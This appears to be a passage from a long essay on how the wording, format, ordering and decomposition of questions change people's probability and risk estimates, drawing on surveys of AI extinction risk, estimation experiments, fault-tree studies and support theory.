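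In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X". It first gave them ten examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The median estimate for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

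The format may not explain all of that difference, because the examples were new too. Someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may choose a number in the same range. A reader who commented on the announcement suggested separating the effects of format and examples by giving one group the lightning and president examples as percentages, and another group odds with more ordinary examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. The institute had not randomly assigned people to formats in this way. An employee thought the tournament's own participants would have been less affected, since the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect much smaller than a factor of 750,000 could change the conclusion.

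Experiments on how people read probabilities separate format from content better. In *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, 534 people judged the same increase in immigration, given either as a percentage or as "1 in X". The share who called it high or very high was 54.1% with the percentage and 76.5% with "1 in X". *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that perceived risk was 11 points higher with "x in 100" than with a percentage, 13 points higher with "x in 1000", and 30 points higher with "1 in x".

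The same probability can seem higher or lower depending on how the odds are written. In seven experiments, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues compared ratios such as 1 in 200 with equivalents such as 5 in 1,000, and people judged the first kind to be more likely (*The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*). When other researchers pooled 11 such comparisons, with 1,131 people in all, they confirmed the effect but found it smaller than the early estimates, with an average of 0.42 standard deviations. It was only 0.18 in later experiments that mostly used numerical scales.

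These results seem to conflict with the survey on extinction, because "1 in X" makes a risk that people read about look larger, yet people who had to answer in that form gave much smaller risks. Both results could hold if "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than "0.1%". Someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 1%, but would need a huge X to give the same impression. This could explain some of the difference, though surely not a factor of 750,000.

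People also seem to avoid percentages below 1, even when they know they are allowed to use them. In *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson had people convert proportions below 1% between frequencies, decimals and displays of dots, and found biases in how people perceived the quantities, converted the numbers and gave their answers. So neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is obviously what the college graduates believed, and many of them may never have had a belief precise enough to convert.

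Splitting the question can make this problem worse. The battery buyer's earlier figures implied a fire risk of about 1 in 1,300, or 0.08%. If the buyer had to give a percentage and rounded up to 1%, the answer would be 13 times too high. If the buyer instead wrote 1% for each of the five causes, the total would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, which is more than 60 times too high. Odds avoid that rounding but can be misread. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. A common denominator, such as 14 in 7,000 and 10 in 7,000, makes the comparison easier.

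### "AI" or a particular use of it

Two people who disagree about whether AI is safe may have different things in mind when they say "AI." In a pilot survey for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people defined AI in their own words. Some described computation, some a machine that imitates human intelligence, and others a sentient, autonomous entity. After they read a one-sentence definition of AI as a way to find patterns in data, 21% said their understanding of AI had changed.

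Even a short description of AI might change the answer. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI to Americans as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, 48% did in the Rethink Priorities poll. Rethink Priorities suspects that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile. But the Rethink Priorities poll also offered more gradations of good and harm, so people who leaned only slightly one way didn't have to choose the neutral answer.

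*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe. Feelings about AI in general were mixed, perhaps leaning towards concern, while support for particular applications varied widely with the task. A German survey published the same year covered 71 tasks, and respondents considered AI that decides legal cases high in risk and low in benefit. Someone giving a single rating for "AI" would have to average over all of these uses, and nobody knows what weights people use.

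A question about one application can still be very general. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, point out that a high risk rating for AI in court doesn't show whether people fear wrongful convictions, biased judgments or a lack of empathy. They gave 488 Germans short scenarios about AI that offers legal advice or settles disputes, and asked participants which risks and benefits they saw and how they weighed them. Participants named a broad range of risks and benefits. Such answers are more useful than a rating to someone who wants to reduce the risk, because each fear needs a different remedy.

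In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) described particular failures to 960 Americans. Each person read a scenario about a chatbot called Waso, invented so that opinions of a real product such as ChatGPT would not affect the answers. In one scenario, the user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants named many risks, whereas earlier research had suggested that people know of only a few, mostly societal, risks of AI. They readily recognized errors in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed problems in how developers build it, such as careless data collection. Some of the detail in their answers may have come from the scenarios, since a person who has just read about a failure has less to imagine.

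These surveys show that specific questions get different and more informative answers, but not that specific questions are less sensitive to wording. To test that, researchers would have to ask some people about a system's overall safety and others about one part of it, use two wordings of each question, and check whether the wording effect was smaller for the part. None of the studies described here did this. Suppose wording changes answers to the general question by 16 points and answers to the specific one by 8. An experiment would need about 1,200 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is easily feasible for an ordinary online survey.

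The Bangladesh experiment hints that narrower questions are, at best, slightly less sensitive to wording. The same people judged whether mobile banking was trustworthy and whether it was safe for two particular purposes. The wording effect was 17.7 points for the broad statement about trustworthiness, and 13.9 and 16.5 points for the narrower ones about safety. The largest effect, 21 points, was for whether mobile banking is easy to use, which is a fairly specific question.

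### Asking about the parts first

If a buyer answers questions about a battery's cells, casing and installer before judging the whole battery, the questionnaire has already partly broken the judgment into subquestions. But the buyer still decides how to combine the earlier answers, and may ignore them.

Schwarz and Strack's review of research on well-being describes an experiment in which people rated their marriage and their life as a whole. When they rated their life first, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.32. When they rated their marriage first, the correlation rose to 0.67, presumably because the marriage was still on their minds when they judged their life. But when the interviewer introduced the two questions together, as one about marriage and one about life as a whole, it fell to 0.18. Schwarz and Strack's explanation is that people in conversation try not to repeat what they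 have just said, so they took the second question to mean "apart from your marriage, how is your life?" Unhappily married people rated their lives higher when they left the marriage out.

People who first rated their work and leisure as well as their marriage seemed to take the general question as a request for a summary of all three. Their general answers correlated only 0.46 with their marriage ratings, since marriage was now one part among three. By the same reasoning, a battery buyer who has rated all five parts will probably include them in an overall rating. If the only earlier question was about installation, and the interviewer introduced the two questions as a pair, the buyer might leave installation out and call the battery safe. The questioner can avoid the ambiguity by saying "taking everything you have just rated into account" or "apart from installation".

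The rise in the correlation did not replicate in Many Labs 2, a large international project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. Among more than 7,000 people, the correlation was slightly lower when the specific question came first. The theory about conversation may still be right, and the project did not test the joint introduction. But evaluators cannot rely on asking about a part first to bring it into the overall judgment.

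YouGov's polls on AI do not establish that question order matters little, although they are sometimes taken as evidence of this. In the first poll, of 20,810 Americans, a question about AI ending humanity followed one that mentioned the fears in the open letter, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. In the second, YouGov moved the question about the pause later, asked first about human extinction in general, and listed AI among nine possible causes. Again, 46% were concerned. YouGov made all these changes at once and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

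Question order can also change many individual answers within a single poll without changing the average. If rating their marriage first makes happily married people more satisfied with life and unhappily married people less so, the two shifts may cancel out. To tell whether answering the specific question affected the overall judgment, researchers need to look at how the answers to the two questions are related, as well as at the averages.

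### When a changed answer is not a mistake

Two logically equivalent descriptions can give the listener different information, which weakens the usual argument that people should judge them the same way. An engineer who says that a valve failed in 8 of 100 tests, rather than that it worked in 92, may be worried about the valve. Psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage, because the choice of words reveals something about the speaker's knowledge or opinion. Likewise, someone in Bangladesh who knew little about mobile banking could reasonably wonder why a researcher was suggesting that it was unsafe.

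Some descriptions also leave things out. For example, "200 people will be saved" might mean that at least 200 will be. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, Michael DeKay and Shiyu Dou asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, and varied how completely they described the options. A complete description would state both how many people are saved and how many are not. Incomplete descriptions accounted for part of the framing effect, but some of it remained when the descriptions were complete. Only 97 people in the original study chose between completely described options. FORRT's entry on the paper lists a successful replication from 2026 with 1,697 people, 477 of whom made that kind of choice.

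Information leakage is harder to rule out, since even a complete description requires a choice of words. It could justify some of the shift in the drug experiment, where a writer who mentions failures may well have doubts about the finding. It is a much less convincing reason to treat a 92% replication rate as no better than a 43% one, because a hint about the writer's opinion should not count for more than the number itself.

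In the survey on extinction, the examples of lightning and presidents gave no information about humanity's survival, but people may have learned from them how small a probability can be. The second answer could therefore be the better one, or it could be an accident of the examples. The two surveys don't show whether 5% or 1 in 15 million is closer to the true chance.

Researchers could test the leakage explanation by telling half the respondents that a coin toss had decided whether they would read "safe" or "unsafe". These respondents would then know that the wording didn't reflect the researcher's opinion. Asking about the weather similarly gave Schwarz and Clore's respondents a reason to disregard their gloom. If the gap between "safe" and "unsafe" disappeared in this group, it would mean that people had been drawing a sensible inference from the wording, but any remaining gap would be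 much harder to defend.

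## Does splitting a numerical estimate make it more accurate?

Rewording a question often changes the answer, but usually nobody can tell which answer is closer to the truth. Experiments on splitting can avoid that problem by using quantities that somebody has counted. In these experiments, splitting made some estimates far more accurate and others worse.

### From postcards to Argentine immigrants

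In the experiment that included the tobacco question, Armstrong and colleagues gave 151 business-school students up to five problems each and made 13 comparisons between direct and split answers. The split answers were significantly more accurate in nine comparisons and very slightly less accurate in one. For tobacco, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split answers.

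The gains were largest where people knew least. In one problem, people estimated how many postcards Philadelphia high-school students had sent to a radio station to win a rock concert at their school. The answer was 66.5 million. In one group of students, the median direct answer was wrong by a factor of 831 and the median split answer by a factor of 148, which is much better but still far off. When the same students estimated the number of American families, both medians were wrong by a factor of only 1.3.

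Splitting therefore seemed sometimes useful and never harmful. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that it helped only with numbers that were both very large and unfamiliar, because people have little intuition for such numbers and tend to guess too low. For example, Armstrong's 1975 paper had misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and other researchers kept citing the figure without questioning it.

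To test the idea, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned each person to answer either directly or through a set of subquestions. They collected 1,078 estimates on ten problems. The table gives the average errors on the ratio scale used in the 1975 experiment, where 1 is a perfect estimate.

| Quantity | True value | Direct error | Split error |
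|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 3.71 inches | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US | 3,540,940 square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million pairs | 19.95 | 15.85 |
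| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 124 million pairs | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Wheat grown in the world per year | 4.24 billion bushels | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large numbers and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a typical gain of roughly 20-fold for the large numbers, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them seems more natural and gives a median improvement of about 3.4 times. The gains for shoes and trousers could be due to chance. Among the small numbers, the result for the coin was clearly better, and only the result for Argentine immigrants was clearly worse. So the evidence that splitting harms ordinary estimates depends heavily on that one problem.

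That problem went wrong because the subquestions were no easier than the original. When people estimated the number of immigrants directly, the middle half of their answers spanned a factor of 10, and their estimates of each part spanned a factor of 10 as well. After the parts were multiplied, the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of about 140. One part was the population of the United States, which the median answer missed by a factor of nearly two, although anyone making a real estimate could have looked it up.

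MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed the 1975 data and a similar 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic. In the 1988 study, six problems had very large answers, and people who estimated them directly disagreed widely. Splitting these problems cut the median error from a factor of 99.3 to 3.0. For five problems with smaller answers and little disagreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting raised the error from 1.8 to 2.3. In the 1975 data, splitting cut the error from 18.0 to 5.7 for the three largest and least familiar numbers, and from 5.4 to 2.3 for one smaller number.

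The factor of 99.3 probably overstates the benefit. MacGregor and Armstrong sorted the 1988 problems after the fact, partly by how much the direct answers disagreed. When answers disagree widely, many of them must be far from the truth. Their new experiment is a better test because they classified its problems mainly by size.

Splitting seems to work mostly by preventing very large errors. Across all ten problems in the new experiment, 9.0% of split answers came within 10% of the true value, slightly fewer than the 10.9% of direct answers. People were overconfident with both methods. Those who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, and those who split the problem expected 32.6%. Splitting the problem apparently made people a little more aware of how much they did not know.

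### How errors combine

The battery buyer's estimate of the fire risk from installation, 1 in 2,000 over ten years, could come from three factors: a 1 in 50 chance that the installer makes a serious wiring mistake, a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector misses it, and a 1 in 4 chance that a missed mistake starts a fire. To see how accurate the product will be, let the error in each factor be

eᵢ = log₁₀(estimate of factor i ÷ true value of factor i).

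An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and one ten times too low has an error of −1. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the error in the product is the sum of the errors in the factors. The variance of that sum is

Var(e) = Σσᵢ² + 2Σρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in factor i, ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors in factors i and j, and the second sum runs over each pair of factors once.

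Suppose each of the three errors has a standard deviation of 0.3, which means that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of about 2. If the errors are independent, the variance of the total is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.52, a factor of 3.3. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the variance rises to 0.27 + 2 × 3 × 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.70 and the standard deviation to 0.84, a factor of 6.9. If a direct estimate of the fire risk has a standard deviation of 0.7, a factor of 5, then splitting is more accurate when the correlation is below about 0.41, as in the first case, and less accurate when it is higher, as in the second.

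The same arithmetic explains the example of the Argentine immigrants. If every factor is as uncertain as the target, the product will be more uncertain than a direct estimate even when the errors are independent. Correlation between the errors increases the uncertainty further.

But correlated errors are not always harmful. In the 1975 experiment, students estimated the American population and the average family size, and the number of families was calculated by dividing the first by the second. Overestimating family size lowers the result, which partly offsets an overestimate of the population.

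An error that everyone shares does not appear in the variance. If people typically guess half the true value for each of three factors, their product will typically be an eighth of the true value, and asking more people will not help. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial with 20 people to find out whether the answer is likely to have seven or more digits, followed by a comparison of how widely people's direct and split estimates vary. This procedure would have ruled out the split for Argentine immigrants, but it cannot detect a mistake that all 20 people make.

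Looking up one of the factors can make splitting much more accurate. If the buyer finds reliable figures on how often inspectors miss wiring mistakes, only two guesses remain. Even with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the standard deviation of the product is then 0.57, and splitting is again more accurate than the direct estimate. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that a forecaster can use known values for some parts, or ask different experts about different parts. Using different experts should also reduce the correlation, though experts with the same training may share the same mistakes.

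### Probabilities and ranges

Probabilities can be averaged as well as multiplied. To estimate the chance that a train will be late, someone could estimate the chance of snow, the chance of a delay if it snows, and the chance of a delay if it does not. The overall probability is the average of the last two, weighted by the chances of snow and no snow. Averaging tends to reduce errors. Suppose the chance of snow is 50%, the chance of a delay is 70% with snow and 30% without, and each of the three estimates has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The error in the combined estimate then has a standard deviation of about 8 points.

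*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a general expression for this kind of random error and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students used the method on 32 general knowledge questions. Their split probabilities were more accurate than their direct ones, and more consistent when they answered the questionnaire again. Splitting seems to have worked by reducing random errors and by making the probabilities less extreme. Making them less extreme might not help with safety, where the true probability may well be extremely small.

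An earlier experiment found almost no benefit. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, asked 107 engineering undergraduates 24 questions about themselves, such as whether they and their mothers had blue eyes. They then asked 58 graduate students to estimate proportions among the answers and paid them according to their accuracy. A graduate student might directly estimate the proportion of blue-eyed undergraduates who had a blue-eyed mother. Burns and Pearl could also calculate that proportion with Bayes' theorem from three other estimates: the proportion of mothers who had blue eyes, the proportion of undergraduates with blue-eyed mothers who had blue eyes themselves, and the proportion of the other undergraduates who had blue eyes.

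The direct and calculated proportions were about equally accurate. Of nine statistically significant differences, five favoured the calculated version and four the direct one. This result fits the pattern for ordinary numbers. Burns and Pearl had chosen everyday subjects that people already knew something about, and someone who can answer the original question reasonably well gains little from answering three others.

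The effect of splitting on people's ranges of uncertainty also matters, because a safety decision often depends on how bad the risk could plausibly be as well as on the best guess. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for five points on a probability distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities. The middle point was their best guess, and the highest was a value they thought had only a 1% chance of being too low. Some people judged the quantity directly, some judged parts chosen by the researchers, and others chose the parts themselves.

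Neither kind of splitting significantly improved the best guesses or the ranges, but splitting did change the direction of the errors. People who judged directly tended to guess too low, often with the truth above the top of their range, while people who split the problem tended to guess too high, often with the truth below the bottom of theirs. Splitting brought no significant improvement even though, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants had found the parts easier to estimate than the whole and the researchers had given them the US population.

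The result is about almanac quantities. It does not imply that splitting would also make people overestimate the risk of an accident, which a cautious safety engineer may prefer to underestimating it.

Hora, Dodd and Hora got a more favourable result the same year, according to MacGregor and Armstrong. They found that splitting gave more accurate estimates of three quantities, including a drug-store chain's sales in Hawaii. All three had at least eight digits, which fits the idea that splitting helps most with large, unfamiliar numbers, but three quantities are too few to establish much more.

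People can also make mistakes when they combine the parts themselves. In *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984) gave college students problems that required combining a general frequency with evidence about a particular case. Students who received no help ignored the general frequency. Listing the relevant factors did not help, and a step-by-step method helped on only one of the two problems. A tutorial worked best, but even then only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% to the second were within 0.10 of the correct probability. The students made many arithmetic errors, which a computer would have avoided.

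But a computer can't correct a false belief about one of the parts. In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989), people learned to split estimates usefully on their own, but misinformation about a single fact could seriously bias the result.

*Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) gives the most favourable summary of this research. It cites a review of 16 studies in which splitting always improved accuracy, and reduced the error by an average of 35% in the eight studies that measured the improvement. "Always" is hard to reconcile with the results of Henrion and colleagues, or with the four small numbers in Armstrong's own 1994 experiment. The review covered forecasting research, much of which is about splitting a series of figures rather than a person's judgment.

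Tessier and Armstrong's own study illustrates the difference. They forecast American hotel sales by estimating the current level and adding the expected change. Their errors fell by 29% with one forecasting model and 45% with another, but the comparison forecasts also started from a current level and added a change. The improvement came from a better estimate of the current level, which they got by averaging a government survey with a statistical model. This is a good reason to combine data sources, but it provides little evidence about whether a person should split a guess.

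Controlled tests on human judgment are scarce. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that only a few studies had compared split forecasts with those of a control group. They also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people. The post found no direct test of multiplying probabilities to forecast whether an event will happen, a method some forecasters have used to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe.

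### Very small probabilities of failure

Safety analysts often multiply probabilities. If a dangerous fault has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year, and two protective devices each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing when it does, the chance of an accident is 1 in a million per year. An engineer may have experience of 1-in-100 events but little or none of 1-in-a-million events. If MacGregor and Armstrong are right about extreme numbers, splitting should help most with estimates like this one.

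They expected very small numbers to cause the same trouble as very large ones, with people guessing too high instead of too low, but none of their ten problems had a very small answer. The college graduates' estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000 when the format and examples changed, which suggests that direct estimates of tiny probabilities can be extremely unreliable. If the error in a direct estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 30, then splitting it into three parts with standard deviations of 0.3 is more accurate even if their errors are perfectly correlated, because the combined standard deviation is only 0.9.

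Shared optimism could still make the split estimate dangerously low. An engineer who trusts the plant's builders may think each of the three probabilities is 1 in 300 when it is 1 in 100. The product will then be 1 in 27 million instead of 1 in a million. By the error ratio used in these experiments, an estimate 27 times too low is as bad as one 27 times too high. Armstrong and colleagues saw that symmetry as an advantage, which it is for counting postcards, but a regulator would much rather have an estimate of risk that is too high.

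The failures themselves may also be connected. If the second protective device fails in 1 of 100 cases overall but in 1 of 10 cases where the first has already failed, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 and not 1 in a million. The engineer could know both devices' average failure rates perfectly and still be wrong by a factor of ten. (This is a problem with the calculation, and it would remain even if the engineer had no bias at all.)

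A less obvious problem is that using one uncertain number twice can make the estimate too low. Suppose two identical valves fail independently, but the analyst does not know whether valves of this type fail 0.1% or 1.9% of the time and considers both equally likely. The average is 1%, and squaring it gives a 100 in a million chance that both valves fail. But if the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 1 in a million, and if it is 1.9%, the chance is 361 in a million. The average of these is 181 in a million, nearly twice the first estimate. With three valves, the correct figure is 3.4 times what the analyst would get by cubing the average rate.

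Nuclear engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, devotes an appendix to it. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), from the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, gives similar advice. Analysts can correct for the correlation if they know which numbers come from the same data. An engineer's general optimism is much harder to correct for, because nobody has measured it.

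Accident records provide only a weak check on the final probability. In his slides, Apostolakis counts one case of core damage, at Three Mile Island, in 3,839 reactor-years of American experience. His statistical estimate from this record has a 90% range of about 1 in 71,000 to 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. Even that range assumes that today's reactors are as risky as the one at Three Mile Island. He rejects this assumption because the industry and its regulators made major changes after the accident.

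Researchers can check some of the parts, though, particularly how often people make mistakes. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews such tests, including a European exercise in which 15 teams estimated the chances of errors by nuclear plant staff. The teams first split the tasks so differently that the organisers could hardly compare the results. In the last phase, the organisers gave every team the same precisely defined error, so the teams only had to assign the numbers. Their probabilities still differed considerably, partly because teams using the same method looked up different entries in its tables. The organisers had no true error rate for comparison, so the exercise could test only whether the teams agreed.

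Another exercise in the review did test accuracy. Barry Kirwan gave 30 analysts descriptions of 30 human errors. Other researchers had observed the rates of nearly all these errors in real plants or simulators. Each analyst estimated the rates using one of three standard methods, and on average 72% of the estimates were within a factor of 10 of the true rate. Boring and colleagues consider this a high degree of precision.

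This accuracy is less impressive if an analyst has to multiply several such estimates. If the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with no overall bias, having 72% within a factor of 10 implies a standard deviation of about 0.93, three times the figure in the battery example. The product of three independent estimates of this quality would typically be wrong by a factor of about 40. Kirwan's scenarios also involved routine and maintenance tasks rather than the diagnosis of an unfolding accident, where people's errors may be harder to predict. None of his analysts estimated the error rates directly, without a method, so we cannot tell from his results whether the methods improved on unaided expert judgment. A group of experienced analysts who simply wrote down a probability for each error would have tested this.

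## Does the choice of parts change the total?

In most of the experiments on splitting estimates, the researchers chose the parts. Armstrong and colleagues split an estimate about tobacco by product, but they could have split it by state or by type of buyer. When people judge how a system might fail, the choice of parts often changes the total, which it would not do if their beliefs were consistent.

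Engineers often break down a safety judgment with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches down into its possible causes. Analysts estimate how likely the lowest causes are and combine those estimates into a probability of the unwanted event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a handbook on the method in 1981. NASA relied on qualitative methods and made serious use of fault trees only after the Challenger accident, according to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

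### A car that won't start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches and a catch-all branch called "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches. Some saw a pruned tree, with three of the six named branches missing. All the students were told that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

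A student who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing share to the catch-all branch. The table gives the average percentages from *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account by the same researchers. It includes a repeat of the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Branch | Students, full tree | Students, first pruned tree | Students, second pruned tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, first pruned tree |
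|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| *Catch-all if nothing were lost* | | *46.8* | *61.1* | | *44.1* |

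Students who saw the full tree gave 39 points to the branches missing from the first pruned tree. Those who saw the pruned tree added only about 6 of those points to the catch-all branch and gave the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. With the second pruned tree, about 15 of 53 points went to the catch-all branch. The benchmark in the last row comes from the answers of people who saw the full tree, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that the answers depended on the tree, but not which tree produced more accurate answers.

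Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, though the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to the catch-all branch, compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. Only 29 mechanics took part, so chance may explain some of the difference, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still failed to adjust completely.

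The answers in this task had to add up to 100, so pruning could change only how people divided the failures. In a second study, the researchers also asked how likely a starting failure was. People who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure was less likely than people who saw the full tree did. An assessor who works from an incomplete tree may therefore both overlook the missing hazards and think the whole system safer than they would have with the full tree.

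Fischhoff and colleagues also changed how the tree divided the same problems. In one version, they split the ignition branch into an ignition system and a distribution system. People attributed about 30% more failures to a set of problems when it appeared as two branches than when it appeared as one. Adding detail to the branches, however, had only small effects. Once a tree mentioned a branch, people could judge fairly well how troublesome it would look when fully described. Leaving the installer off a battery's fault tree should therefore matter far more than describing the installer's possible mistakes only briefly.

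### Why the catch-all branch gets too little

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. Someone who reads about batteries and fuel pumps may never think of the starter motor. Another is ambiguity. If it isn't clear where a corroded cable belongs, people may count it under "battery" when the designer of the tree meant it for another branch. A third is credibility. People may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, which would make it sensible to leave little for "other".

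Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was. To measure availability, they had people think of causes of the fault, and to measure ambiguity, they had them sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it where the categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though people had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like.

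The credibility result is the most interesting because information leakage can justify some framing effects, but apparently not this one. Russo and Kolzow's participants underweighted the missing causes mainly because they didn't think of them.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, so two descriptions of the same event must have the same probability. In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions. Each description has a certain support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

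P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)].

Describing an event by naming its component cases is called unpacking. If A consists of the cases A₁ and A₂, the theory (in a slightly later version) assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The middle term is the support for a single description that names both cases. It may be greater than the support for A because naming the cases can remind people of one they had forgotten or make one more prominent. The term on the right is the sum of the support for each case when people judge the cases separately.

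Suppose the battery buyer gives "a fire within ten years" a support of 1 and "no fire" a support of 99. The judged probability of a fire is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. The buyer is then asked how likely a fire is "from the cells, the charging control, the casing, the installation or anything else". If these five cases have supports of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and naming them leads the buyer to count each one's full support, the total is 2 and the judged probability is 2 ÷ (2 + 99), or about 2%. This is nearly double the first judgment, although both questions cover the same fires.

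Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. A salesman could ask how likely a fire is, as opposed to the battery running normally for ten years, wearing out harmlessly or being replaced early. If naming those alternatives raises the support for "no fire" from 99 to 150, the judged probability of a fire falls to about 0.7%, even though the facts are the same in all three versions.

Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the main predictions. When there were only two possibilities, people's probabilities for them added up to 100%, as they should. When people judged several component cases separately, the probabilities typically added up to more than the probability they gave to the whole. Later researchers found that unpacking also raised the judged probability of product failures and trial verdicts. In an experiment with 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people,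 those who first considered five ways a missing person could have left the search area thought it more likely that the person had left.

Slovic and colleagues had anticipated the problem this creates for anyone who wants to reassure the public. They imagined an engineer who argues that burying nuclear waste in a salt bed is safe by going through every way the radioactivity could escape and showing that each is improbable. The audience may leave thinking that they had never realized so many things could go wrong.

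Whether unpacking makes a judgment more accurate depends on how the original judgment was wrong. If the buyer's 1% was too low because they forgot about the installer, 2% is an improvement. But the buyer's separate estimates for the five causes implied a risk of only about 0.08%. If that figure is roughly right, the 1% was already far too high and naming the causes made the judgment worse, so a larger total is not evidence of a more thorough analysis.

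### When naming cases lowers the total

Sometimes unpacking a category into examples lowers its judged probability instead. In an early experiment, students gave a higher probability to death from "a natural cause" than to death from "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". The two phrases cover the same deaths, and support theory implies that the second should seem at least as likely as the first.

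Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, tested whether the choice of examples affects the judged probability of a category. Unpacking the category into typical cases did not change its judged probability, but unpacking it into atypical cases lowered it. Support theory as it stood could not explain the fall, and it did not easily explain the lack of a rise with typical cases. Atypical examples may make people interpret the whole category more narrowly. Someone asked about asthma, flu or "some other natural cause" may think of minor illnesses and forget heart disease, even though the last phrase includes it.

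A question about battery fires "caused by a gnawed cable, a lightning strike or anything else" might get a lower estimate than one that names no causes. Similarly, a safety report that starts with rare hazards could make a system look safer than one that starts with common ones, even if both end with the same catch-all phrase.

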